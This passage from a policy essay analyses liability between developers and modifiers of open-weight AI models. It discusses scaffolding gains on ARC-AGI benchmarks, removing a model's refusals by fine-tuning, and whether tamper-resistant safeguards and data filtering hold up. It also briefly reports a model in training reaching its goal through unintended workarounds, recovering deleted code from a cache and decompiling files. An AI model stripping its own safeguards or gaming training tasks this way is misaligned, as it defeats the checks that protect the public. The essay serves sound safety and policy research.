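More recent results compare current models with and without particular scaffolding. In February 2026, an independent researcher had the leading system on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the system. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle, working from text, from pictures or by writing a program. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts together and pick two answers.

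The system scored 72.9 percent. On their own, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent. (Land also quotes 54.0 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but that score belongs to another outside system, built by the company Poetiq.) The system cost about $39 per puzzle to run, compared with $1.90 for GPT-5.2 alone.

OpenAI could have foreseen the kind of improvement Land made to GPT-5.2, since making many attempts and choosing among them was already one of Davidson and colleagues' five categories of improvement in 2023. Land developed his method on earlier models before putting GPT-5.2 into it in December 2025, so a modification can be largely finished before the model it improves exists. Developers can test for this by running a new model in the best public scaffolding, though they can't test it alongside a competitor's unreleased model.

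The largest measured effects of scaffolding are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on the same day, both from tests that ARC Prize ran. The model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard scaffolding, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with features that OpenAI had designed to preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. Because OpenAI designed those features, the gain shows how much scaffolding can matter, but not what outsiders contributed.

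Outsiders have claimed a similar jump. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5, against 30.16 percent on the official leaderboard. The scaffolding let the model search its past moves and write programs, and it wrote 734 across 25 games. Strands Agents was promoting its own software and mentions no check by ARC Prize, so the two scores may not be comparable.

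| Model and test | Less scaffolding | More scaffolding | Who designed the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-2 (with two other models) | 52.9% | 72.9% | Land |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, "high" effort | 54.8% | 99.9% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, "max" effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% | 99.95% (unverified) | Strands Agents |

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was "puzzled" by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and suspicious of it because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The company reports that preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled the score. A developer that knew less about its model might have believed the first result.

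More scaffolding doesn't always help. ARC Prize describes a 2026 competition entry, built on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, that did best with all the extra scaffolding switched off. These tests also use puzzles and games, and a 20-point gain on them doesn't imply an equal gain at breaking into power companies. But they do show that D can't treat its bare model's score as a good estimate of what M's agent will do.

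Land and Strands Agents worked with hosted models, so hosting doesn't stop outsiders from adding capability, though it lets the developer respond.

### Fine-tuning a model for the worst case

A developer can attack its own model before release to better estimate the capability others could add. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier developers had mostly tested only the released version, by measuring how often it refused dangerous requests.

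They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. (M could have afforded this.) They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best internal training methods:

- To remove the refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It soon refused almost none of them and kept its other abilities.
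- To make it better at biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory instructions with deliberate errors for it to find.
- To make it better at hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles from competitions, with a computer terminal and a web browser.

The retrained model was compared with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", its label for a capability that significantly increases the risk of severe harm. In biology, the retrained model did substantially better than before retraining, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. An outside group, SecureBio, ran four more tests, on which the two models were about equal.

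Retraining barely changed the hacking results. The retrained model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but within the margin of error, and without hints neither it nor o3 ever broke through any of five simulated networks. Removing refusals couldn't help because the original model had not refused these tasks. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and specialist training didn't fix those.

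OpenAI released the model partly because of this study. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its method was much more demanding than a test of refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment should cover a "reasonable range" of ways a malicious party could modify the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case fine-tuning as necessary before any open release. If D skipped such a test, the utility could cite both documents as evidence that a careful developer would have run it.

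### Improvements that come after the test

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Their training data was small and included no newly discovered flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although earlier studies had found that splitting a job among several agents can produce better results. They also didn't add back the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which a determined modifier might do.

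These limits become more serious over time because modifiers can apply the scaffolding of 2028 to weights from 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that, without advance tracking, people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. There is also no agreed way to estimate the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to do so rigorously, even for realistic kinds of tampering.

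Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means treating the model as already somewhat more capable than the tests show. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in as few as 10 percent of its attempts, and met a danger threshold if it passed half the tasks.

Suppose D would refuse to publish any model that could complete 40 percent of a set of simulated attacks, and its own worst-case version completes 25 percent. If D expects later scaffolding to add at most 10 points, it can publish. If it expects 20 points, as in Land's case, the total of 45 percent exceeds its limit, and D should host the model instead. Nobody can say which figure is right, because the gain depends on the task and on methods that don't exist yet. But D would at least have to choose one and explain it, and a court could compare it with what researchers knew at the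 time.

A hosted model needs a smaller buffer, because D can test it again whenever a better method appears.

### What the modifier knows

A company that builds an agent from someone else's model has information that the original developer lacks. It knows what the agent is for, which data and tools it added and who the customers are, and it can test the finished agent. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, and many were apparently modified versions of others. The original developer can't study that many variations one by one, but it can study the main types, as OpenAI did.

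D knows more than M about the base model, including its training data, the abilities it was trained to withhold and the ways it failed in tests. Without this information, even a careful modifier can make a dangerous mistake. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. M could train D's model to write clearer security reports and not realise that it had also become more willing to attack.

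Having the weights helps M find such problems, since it can examine the model more closely than a customer who fine-tunes it through an interface. Because open release gives modifiers both more control and more ability to check their changes, it strengthens the case for holding M responsible for its own testing, provided D has told it what to look for.

Williams and colleagues argue that the law should require some of this exchange. It could require an original developer to publish its model's capabilities and limits, and to state how far someone can modify the model before the developer's safety assessment no longer applies. It could require a modifier to stay within those limits or do its own assessment, and to report incidents to the original developer. If D had warned that the model became good at hacking once its refusals were removed, M could not claim that it didn't know. D would have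 to leave out some details because a full account would also help attackers. Wallace and colleagues, for example, described their training only in general terms.

### Foreseeability under each rule

The table sorts the changes by what D could have known before release, assuming that it ran a serious worst-case test.

| Change | Kind | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusals | Foreseeable | Foreseeable, since D can do it and measure the result |
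| Fine-tuning with existing methods | Foreseeable | Roughly foreseeable, though M may have better data |
| Adding existing public scaffolding | Foreseeable | Roughly foreseeable, if D tries it |
| Adding scaffolding or training methods invented later | Foreseeable in general terms | Not foreseeable |
| Combining the model with another company's later model | Foreseeable in general terms | Not foreseeable |

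A change whose kind nobody could have foreseen is possible, but none of the cases above is an example.

If D alone is strictly liable, it pays for the harm in every row, so it has a good reason to run the test, and its insurer could require one. For the last two rows, D can only leave a larger buffer, host the model or withhold it, and the insurer has to charge for a risk that neither can measure.

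Joint liability under the ARCH Act depends on what must be "reasonably foreseeable". If D needs to foresee only the kind of harm, the clause gives it very little protection, because almost any capable model could become a hacking agent. If D must also foresee roughly how capable the modified model would be, it escapes liability when the model turns out far more capable than it could have foreseen, and the utility might have only M to sue. The first reading fits better with how courts usually treat foreseeability. On either reading, D should be judged by what it could have discovered rather than what it actually knew.

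Under a fault-based rule, D has a strong defence if it ran a worst-case test and left a sensible safety margin, and the danger came from a method that nobody had at the time. The defence is weak if an ordinary fine-tune would have revealed the danger. M can't use the same defence, because it already had the new method and could have tested the result. But M can pay so little that the utility would still bear most of the loss.

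A liability shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444 makes foresight matter much less, but it could discourage developers from testing their models. That bill withheld protection from a developer that caused harm recklessly, which usually means ignoring a serious risk it knew about. Bad results from a worst-case test could give a developer that knowledge, while a developer that never ran the test could say it had only been careless and keep its protection. Making the test a condition of the shield would avoid this problem.

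## Whether liability would produce models that resist tampering

A developer that foresees a dangerous modification may still have no good way to prevent it. Supporters of developer liability hope that the threat of damages will lead companies to make their safeguards harder to remove. This can work only if effective safeguards exist and cost a developer less than the damages they would save it. Researchers have made real progress in keeping knowledge of dangerous biology out of models, but nothing they have published would clearly have stopped M from building a hacking agent on D's open weights. Strict liability might simply lead D to host its model instead of releasing the weights.

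### Training safeguards to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Researchers measure such an attempt in steps, each of which is a single adjustment of the weights based on a small batch of examples. Ordinary refusals can disappear after a few steps.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues reported what they called the first method to withstand their own rigorous tests. They first trained a model so that text about weapons produced something close to random noise inside it, while its other abilities stayed the same. They then adjusted the weights again so that later fine-tuning would be less likely to restore the lost knowledge. They claimed that the safeguard survived up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 simulated attackers.

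Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of these tests on the models the original team had released. Small changes in the set-up made the safeguard look much weaker, and sometimes random variation between runs was enough. They found the same problem with a second method, RepNoise. In some settings, the worst of five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected version. They also found that methods meant to make a model forget something often left the information easy to recover.

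Qi and colleagues accept that such safeguards may still make an attack harder. They compare the safeguards to household safes, which can be rated against a limited kind of burglary. A TL-15 rating, for example, means the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for models would help a court, because the utility could check D's model against a specific claim. If D said only that its model was "tamper-resistant", the two sides could argue about what that meant.

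### Removing hazardous material from the training data

A model can't provide information it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, compared with 500 billion in D's invented model. They first searched the training text for words connected with biological threats, and more than 90 percent of the documents passed this check. In the more selective version of the filter, a small AI model then selected which flagged documents to remove. The whole filter used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

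The filtered models did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without a list of choices. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. When they tried to teach the models the missing biology, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. That is three times as much text as M used in the invented case, and more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards could withstand.

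Harmless fine-tuning didn't weaken the filtered models either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Filtering would therefore help keep careful modifiers from removing a safeguard by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of the whole attack at about $200 and adds that nobody seems to have rigorously studied how resistance changes as models get larger. Finding the right text could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing. The biology material in these tests came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect, which might stop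 a hobbyist but not a government.

Filtering also has several gaps:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search engine. (O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could read the information directly, so the model might add little.)
- Circuit breaking helped with supplied information, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.
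- Filtering doesn't seem to stop bad behaviour, such as writing abuse or agreeing to help with a crime. The researchers suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a general willingness to do harm does not.
- The tests measured knowledge through multiple-choice questions, and a better attack might have recovered more of it.

Spending more on tamper resistance doesn't always improve it. The same team tried teaching models false information about biological threats and found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering alone.

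Some work published in 2026 examines how to measure resistance to tampering. *TamperTest*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes software that checks a model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning, not just before and after, and combines the results into one score. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of the problem, because people who run a model themselves may be able to get around its safeguards more easily without retraining it. A developer's model could therefore score well on resistance to one kind of tampering and still be easy to misuse in another way.

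### Hosting the model and controlling fine-tuning

If D hosts its model, it can monitor customers and cut them off. It can also test M's altered copy before M uses it, and screen requests and answers with separate software that M's fine-tuning doesn't affect.

Hosting also makes filtering more useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could remove hazardous knowledge from a model and keep it in a separate database that the model could use only when answering trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. With open weights, anyone who had the missing material could give it to the model.

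These controls can fail too. Qi and colleagues note that people have removed safeguards from hosted models by fine-tuning them, and that suspicious training data can be hard to recognise. But D can change its checks once it discovers the problem.

### Scaffolding and useful abilities

Safeguards for open-weight models are mostly designed to stop people from changing what a model knows or how it behaves. M's scaffolding doesn't need to change the model's knowledge or behavior, and it can look up facts the model lacks.

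An ability that is both useful and dangerous, such as finding weaknesses in networks, is even harder to deal with. M would have no product if D removed the ability, but leaving it in would let U misuse the agent without anyone tampering with the model.

O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of biology questions instead of deciding for themselves which knowledge is too dangerous. D could probably remove specialised texts on dangerous viruses without most customers noticing. But hacking draws on ordinary programming, so a filter strict enough to prevent it might also make the model much worse at writing software. Hosting would let D watch how people used M's agent, but an authorised security test and a crime can look very similar from D's servers.

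### How much resistance a developer would buy

The standard economic model assumes that a developer spends on safety until one more dollar would save it only one dollar in expected damages. Shavell's formula adds the cost of care, x, to the expected damage, p(x)L. A developer that bears only a share s of the loss minimises x + s·p(x)·L instead. A developer that bears the whole loss buys every precaution that is worth its cost, while one that bears a quarter of it stops once an extra dollar prevents less than four dollars of harm.

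Suppose that M's agent is the only source of risk and that D can choose among four levels of tamper resistance. M can again spend $500,000 to check its customers' authorisations, which removes a third of the remaining risk. The last two columns give the chance of a $2 billion attack.

| D's tamper resistance | Total cost to D | If M skips the check | If M checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
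| Basic | $1 million | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Strong | $6 million | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Extreme | $26 million | 1.5% | 1.0% |

If D bears the whole loss and M skips the check, basic resistance costs D $1 million and saves it $12 million in expected damages. Strong resistance costs another $5 million and saves another $12 million. Extreme resistance would cost another $20 million and save only $6 million more, so D stops at strong resistance. If D bears a quarter of the loss and M checks, each of the first two improvements saves D only $2 million, so D stops at basic resistance.

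The next table shows what D and M would do under four rules. Each amount is the cost of their precautions plus the expected damage. The best possible result is strong resistance with a check, at $30.5 million. Liability is strict unless the table says otherwise. Under shared liability, D ultimately owes 25 percent and M owes 75 percent, but D covers whatever M can't pay.

| Who is liable | M has $20 million | M has $5 billion |
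|---|---|---|
| D alone | Strong, no check: $42 million | Strong, no check: $42 million |
| M alone | None, no check: $60 million | None, check: $40.5 million |
| D and M share | Strong, no check: $42 million | Basic, check: $33.5 million |
| D, with full recourse if M was careless | Strong, no check: $42 million | Strong, check: $30.5 million |

Making the original developer solely liable produces a more tamper-resistant model, but whoever modifies the model no longer has any reason to check it. That check would have cost $500,000 and prevented $12 million of expected damage.

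Recourse solves the problem only when M can pay. If M is rich, it will buy the check, because skipping it would expose M to $36 million of expected claims from D. If M has $20 million, it expects to lose only $360,000 by skipping the check, which is less than the check costs. M would need about $28 million before the threat of recourse changed its decision. Under negligence, $20 million was just enough to make M careful when the chance of an attack was 3 percent. D's precautions have lowered that chance, so M is less worried about a lawsuit.

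If D hosts the model, it can also make the check a condition of access and cut M off for skipping it. That threat works even if M has almost no money, because M would lose its business immediately.

### Why a liable developer might host instead

So far, D's only choice has been how resistant to make an open model. In the earlier example of release decisions, D would earn $50 million by releasing the weights or $40 million by hosting the model, and hosting would prevent nine-tenths of the harm.

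With strong resistance, D would spend $6 million and expect to pay $36 million in damages, leaving $8 million of its $50 million. If D hosted the model without extra resistance, the chance of disaster would fall from 3 percent to 0.3 percent. D would expect to pay $6 million in damages and keep $34 million, so it would host. The public would lose $300 million of benefits from open release, which is much more than the reduction in expected harm.

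Strict liability would therefore produce a resistant open model only if resistance worked well enough to compete with hosting. The required technique may not exist yet, and D has limited reason to invent it, because D would pay for the research while other developers could copy a published solution and reduce their own damages. *Deep Ignorance* was written by researchers at the non-profit group EleutherAI, the British government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, which suggests that public and charitable funding may be a better way to pay for such research.

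Liability could do more to spread a technique that already exists. D might argue in a negligence case that no better safeguard was available, but the filtering results weaken that defence for biological weapons. If D could have removed the most dangerous texts using less than 1 percent of its training compute, a jury might well ask why it didn't. The percentage should be lower for a larger model trained on the same text, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the model's size. D could answer that nobody had tested the method on a model as large as its own. The filtering results are also little evidence about hacking, so they would not help the utility much.

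### When regulators set a minimum for only one firm

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how an original developer and a modifier respond to each other. The model concerns minimum safety standards rather than liability, but it shows how one firm can leave safety work to the other.

The two firms first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the technology to safety level β₀, and the modifier raises it to β₁. Revenue is r times the final safety level, and the developer receives a share δ. Their profits are:

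- developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- modifier: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm, and the squares make each further improvement cost more than the last. Without regulation, the developer raises safety to δr/2c₀ and the modifier adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁, so each firm's contribution is proportional to its share of the revenue.

The table sets r, c₀ and c₁ to 1 and divides the revenue equally. The minimum levels come from Laufer and colleagues' examples.

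| Minimum safety level | Developer reaches | Final level | Developer's profit | Modifier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49, for the modifier only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the modifier | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the developer stops investing because it knows the law will force the modifier to make up the difference. Safety falls slightly, and the modifier loses nearly all its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard applied only to the modifier will have this effect however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

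When both firms must meet safety standards, safety doubles and both earn more. Each firm benefits when the other invests in safety, because customers pay more for a safer product, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to invest. Regulation makes both promises credible. In nearly 50,000 simulated games that added performance as a second quality, some weak standards again backfired and some pairs of standards again helped both firms.

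The result supports dividing responsibility when D hosts the model and shares M's revenue. If the law made only M responsible for safety, D could cut its own safety spending and rely on M's. In the liability example, D likewise spends nothing on resistance to tampering when only M is liable.

The result fits open weights less well. In the economic model, if D gets none of M's revenue, D invests nothing in safety even without regulation, so a standard for M can't make D invest less. If the law required D to invest, D would lose money and so would not release its AI model. Safety also increases revenue in the economic model, but M's customers might not pay extra to protect the power company, which never bought M's agent. Liability could create a reason to invest even if customers won't pay for safety, but Laufer and colleagues don't include damages in their model.

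### Liability as a reason not to investigate

A developer can't spend sensibly on tamper resistance unless it knows how easily people can remove its safeguards, and Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage it from finding out. A bad test result could help the utility prove that D's model caused the attack. It would also show that D knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. D could use a good testing record to show that it had been careful, but its lawyers might still prefer not to have bad results in writing.

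Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation. Ramakrishnan thinks it is more serious for AI, because regulators often require drug or chemical companies to test their products, but no comparable American rules cover AI developers. The public also depends heavily on these companies for information, since they employ many of the leading experts and control the newest models.

Strict liability would only partly solve this problem. D would owe compensation whether or not it knew about the weakness, but evidence that it knew could still increase punitive damages. Strict liability could even make D more reluctant to create evidence that its model had caused harm, because the utility would no longer also have to prove carelessness.

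Ramakrishnan points out that this could affect how a developer releases its model. A hosted service can keep records of what its users did, while a victim may be unable to prove which open model an anonymous attacker used. Suppose hosting a model carries a 1 percent chance of a $2 billion attack, and victims could trace 90 percent of such attacks to the developer. The developer would expect to pay $18 million in damages. Open release doubles the chance of an attack, but victims could trace only 40 percent of them, so the developer would expect to pay $16 million and would save money by choosing the more dangerous release. Under negligence, it would also have to consider whether a jury might find open release careless.

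The effect would be weaker for M's agent, because M's records would show that it used D's model. It would be stronger if U had downloaded the weights and altered them himself.

Developers' public reports are consistent with Ramakrishnan's concern. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed, although OpenAI published its worst-case tests soon afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues report that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the results. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason for disclosing so little, but companies also want to protect their reputations and trade secrets and to avoid helping attackers.

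### Requiring tests before release

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to make ignorance more expensive. If a developer had wrongfully caused harm, a legislature could add to the damages when it:

- had failed to discover or disclose the harmful incident
- had not employed competent, independent investigators to look for risks of that kind.

After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers could also be personally liable if the company had not employed such investigators, or if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster. The rule about precautions could encourage developers to filter their data, because once one leading developer did so, another that chose not to would risk penalties if someone used its model to make a biological weapon.

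But Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can fully remove the incentive to avoid finding problems. He also worries about a developer that has already caused more damage than it can pay for. With little left to lose, it might take even greater risks before the trial in the hope of earning enough to survive.

He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is hurt, with government officials or independent experts checking their work. In a 2024 newspaper article, he argued that such regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better approach. He changed his mind partly because highly dangerous capabilities had begun to appear. Trout also presents liability and compulsory insurance as a complement to regulation, not a full replacement.

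A regulator could require D to test how much tampering its model withstands, including when the model is used with common scaffolding, and to give the results to independent experts before publishing the weights. D would have to run the test even if the results might hurt it in court. The regulator could also set standards for modifiers, though it would struggle to find them all. If the tests showed that M's kind of modification was easy and dangerous, and D had no safeguard to prevent it, the regulator could require D to host the model instead of publishing the weights.

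## Dividing a harm between the base model and its modification

Suppose D published its weights, and a court finds that D and M were both careless. The court may then have to decide how much of the utility's $2 billion loss came from D's model and how much from M's changes. The shares used in earlier examples, 25 percent for D and 75 percent for M, were assumptions. In a real case somebody would have to defend those numbers, and there is no agreed method for calculating them.

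### Why both companies count as causes

A court usually starts by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. M would have had nothing to modify without D's model, which would probably have refused or failed without M's changes. Both companies therefore caused the attack under this test, so it can't divide the loss between them. U and the company that made the chips also count as causes. Other rules, such as foreseeability, would excuse the chip maker but could easily leave both D and M liable.

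Nuclear law mostly avoids this problem. After a reactor accident, investigators can usually trace the release to one installation with one licensed operator. Several suppliers may have contributed to the failure, but under channeling the victims don't have to wait for a court to measure each contribution. Fine-tuning mixes D's work and M's work in the same weights, and nobody can identify the particular weights responsible for the attack.

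### Three ways to divide the same risk

Suppose experts build a copy of the utility's network and attack it many times. D's model, with only basic tools, breaks in on 5 percent of attempts. M's training data and software succeed on 0 percent, because they can't do anything without a model. D's model combined with M's data and software succeeds on 40 percent.

D and M therefore created 40 percentage points of risk between them. D's share depends on whose work the court counts first:

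- **D first.** D added 5 points and M added the other 35. D's share is 5/40, or 12.5 percent.
- **D last.** M added nothing, and D then added all 40 points. D's share is 40/40, or 100 percent.
- **The average of both orders.** D added (5 + 40)/2 = 22.5 points, so its share is 22.5/40, or 56.25 percent. M added (35 + 0)/2 = 17.5 points, or 43.75 percent.

The average is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group produces together. D would owe $250 million under the first method, $2 billion under the second and $1.125 billion under the third.

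Better experiments wouldn't show which answer is right, because all three use the same measurements. Counting D first treats its model as part of the background and makes M responsible for everything that changed, which seems fair if M knew how much danger it was adding. Counting D last treats modifiers as part of the background, which seems fairer if D knew that somebody was almost certain to do what M did. The average gives these two views equal weight, which is also a moral choice.

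### The Shapley value in tort law

*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) defends the Shapley value as a starting point for courts. It also requires any division to make each party pay at least the damage it would have caused alone and no more than the damage its participation added. Here D must pay at least 12.5 percent and M can pay at most 87.5 percent.

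The assumed 25 percent for D is within those limits. *How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) shows that every acceptable division implies a weight for each party. If D pays 25 percent, or 10 of the 40 points, it pays for its own 5 points and one-seventh of the other 35. A judge who chose 25 percent would have to explain why it was fair for D to pay one-seventh of those 35 points.

Their formulas divide damage that has already happened, while the example divides chances. The formulas would fit exactly if D's model could have done $250 million of damage to the utility's office computers by itself, and M's changes let the agent do another $1.75 billion of damage to the control systems. D would then pay $250 million plus half of $1.75 billion, which again comes to $1.125 billion.

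The equal weights lead to odd results. If D's model succeeds at rate b, the finished agent succeeds at rate c, and M's work can do nothing alone, D's share is (1 + b/c)/2. This is never less than half, so D would owe half even if its model had been harmless and M had spent years making it dangerous.

The result is stranger when U is included, because the criminal who chose to attack a power company gets the same share as the company that trained the model. If no attack happens without U's instruction, averaging over the six possible orders of the three parties gives 35.4 percent to D, 29.2 percent to M and 35.4 percent to U. The calculation measures only how much the harm depended on each party, so the court has to decide separately how much blame each one deserves. Ferey and Dehez allow for this by letting a judge change the weights to reflect fault.

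Ferey and Dehez also accept that a fair division may give companies too little reason to be careful. In some circumstances, good incentives would require each company to pay for all the harm it could have prevented. D would then pay $2 billion and M $1.75 billion, for a total of $3.75 billion, so the utility would receive far more than it lost unless somebody else took the excess. Ferey and Dehez suggest that a court could choose the acceptable division with the best incentives. In the earlier tamper-resistance example, D stopped at basic resistance when it bore a quarter of the loss. That would be a reason to give D more than 25 percent if M could also pay its share. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) also considers Shapley shares in relation to incentives.

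Another difficulty is that M could have used a different base model. If M's agent would have succeeded 30 percent of the time with C's open model, M's work adds 30 points without D. D then adds 5 points if the court counts D first and 10 if it counts D last, so D's average share falls from 56.25 to 18.75 percent, although D has done nothing differently. A court might reasonably refuse to reduce D's share because of a model that M never used. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the method to the related problem of harms with more causes than were needed to produce them.

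### How judges combine causation with fault

Courts already make similar divisions without the formula. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an English case that Ferey and Dehez discuss, a bank employee whose leg had been weakened by childhood polio fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. Her hospital then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust.

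The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 to the fall alone and £112,008 to the amputation. It made the bank responsible for all of the first amount. It also made the bank responsible for 25 percent of the second, because the fall had brought the claimant to the hospital but the doctors were much more to blame for the amputation. The bank's final share was about £81,947, or 49 percent of the total.

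If a court treated D like the bank, D would pay $250 million plus 25 percent of the remaining $1.75 billion. The total, $687.5 million, is 34 percent of the loss, compared with 56.25 percent under equal weights.

The American Law Institute recommends a similar two-step method. A court first separates the damage into parts that different people caused, then divides each part according to responsibility. The first step works if D's model could have damaged the office computers without M's help. If the whole $2 billion came from a single shutdown that needed both companies' work, the court cannot separate the damage, and the result depends entirely on the judge's or jury's view of who was more responsible.

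### Testing the two models side by side

Someone still has to find out what D's model could do without M. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the base model so that experts can try to reproduce the harmful behaviour on both versions. If the base model behaves well under standard conditions, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation, unless the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warn about known limits.

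This should work well when a modifier has added a capability. It can be badly misleading when the modifier has removed safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a network looks the same in a simple test as one that doesn't know how. To tell the difference, experts would also have to test D's model with its refusals removed and nothing else changed. Suppose they get these results:

| Version | Successful attacks |
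|---|---|
| D's model as released | 5% |
| D's model with only the refusals removed | 30% |
| M's finished agent | 40% |

M's changes raised the success rate by 35 points, but 25 of those points came from an ability that D had already trained into the model. If the court uses 30 percent as D's starting point, D's average share rises from 56.25 to 87.5 percent, and D would owe another $625 million.

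The third test can't show who is responsible for the 25 points. D trained the ability and knew that its safeguards were easy to remove, but M chose to remove them. It would still be sensible to run all three tests, because the court would then know what it was deciding and couldn't guess the results in advance. For example, when OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the change mattered a lot in biology and hardly at all in hacking.

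D's share also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt is independent, D's unmodified model has a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of breaking in at least once in ten tries, and M's agent has a 99 percent chance. D's average share then rises from 56.25 percent to 70 percent, so the court would have to know whether U could keep trying without anyone noticing.

The experts also need to run enough attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 36 percent chance of failing all 20 attempts in a test, which could make D's model look harmless. Hacker and Holweg cite evidence that even redundant wording in a request can make a model's answers much worse, so D and M would probably also argue over the exact wording of the requests.

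Success rates also don't show what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for an attack. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which modifies an open model for programming, deleted features from software projects and trained its model to write them again. During training, the model sometimes found unexpected workarounds. In one case it recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled program files to reconstruct a third party's programming interface. If M's agent had chosen the power company by itself, experts would have to check whether D's original model had the same tendency or M's training had produced it.

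### Computing power as a measure of contribution

Dividing the loss by training compute would be much simpler. If D used three-quarters of the total, it would pay three-quarters of the damages. Companies usually record how much compute they use, and nobody would have to reconstruct an attack.

Cursor's earlier model, Composer 2, shows how poorly this can match what each company contributed. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as Composer 2's base. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot's Kimi account that confirms this and describes Cursor's access as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

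Cursor tested both models on three sets of programming tasks. The last two columns are based on the assumption that Cursor's training has no value without a base model, as in the example of D and M.

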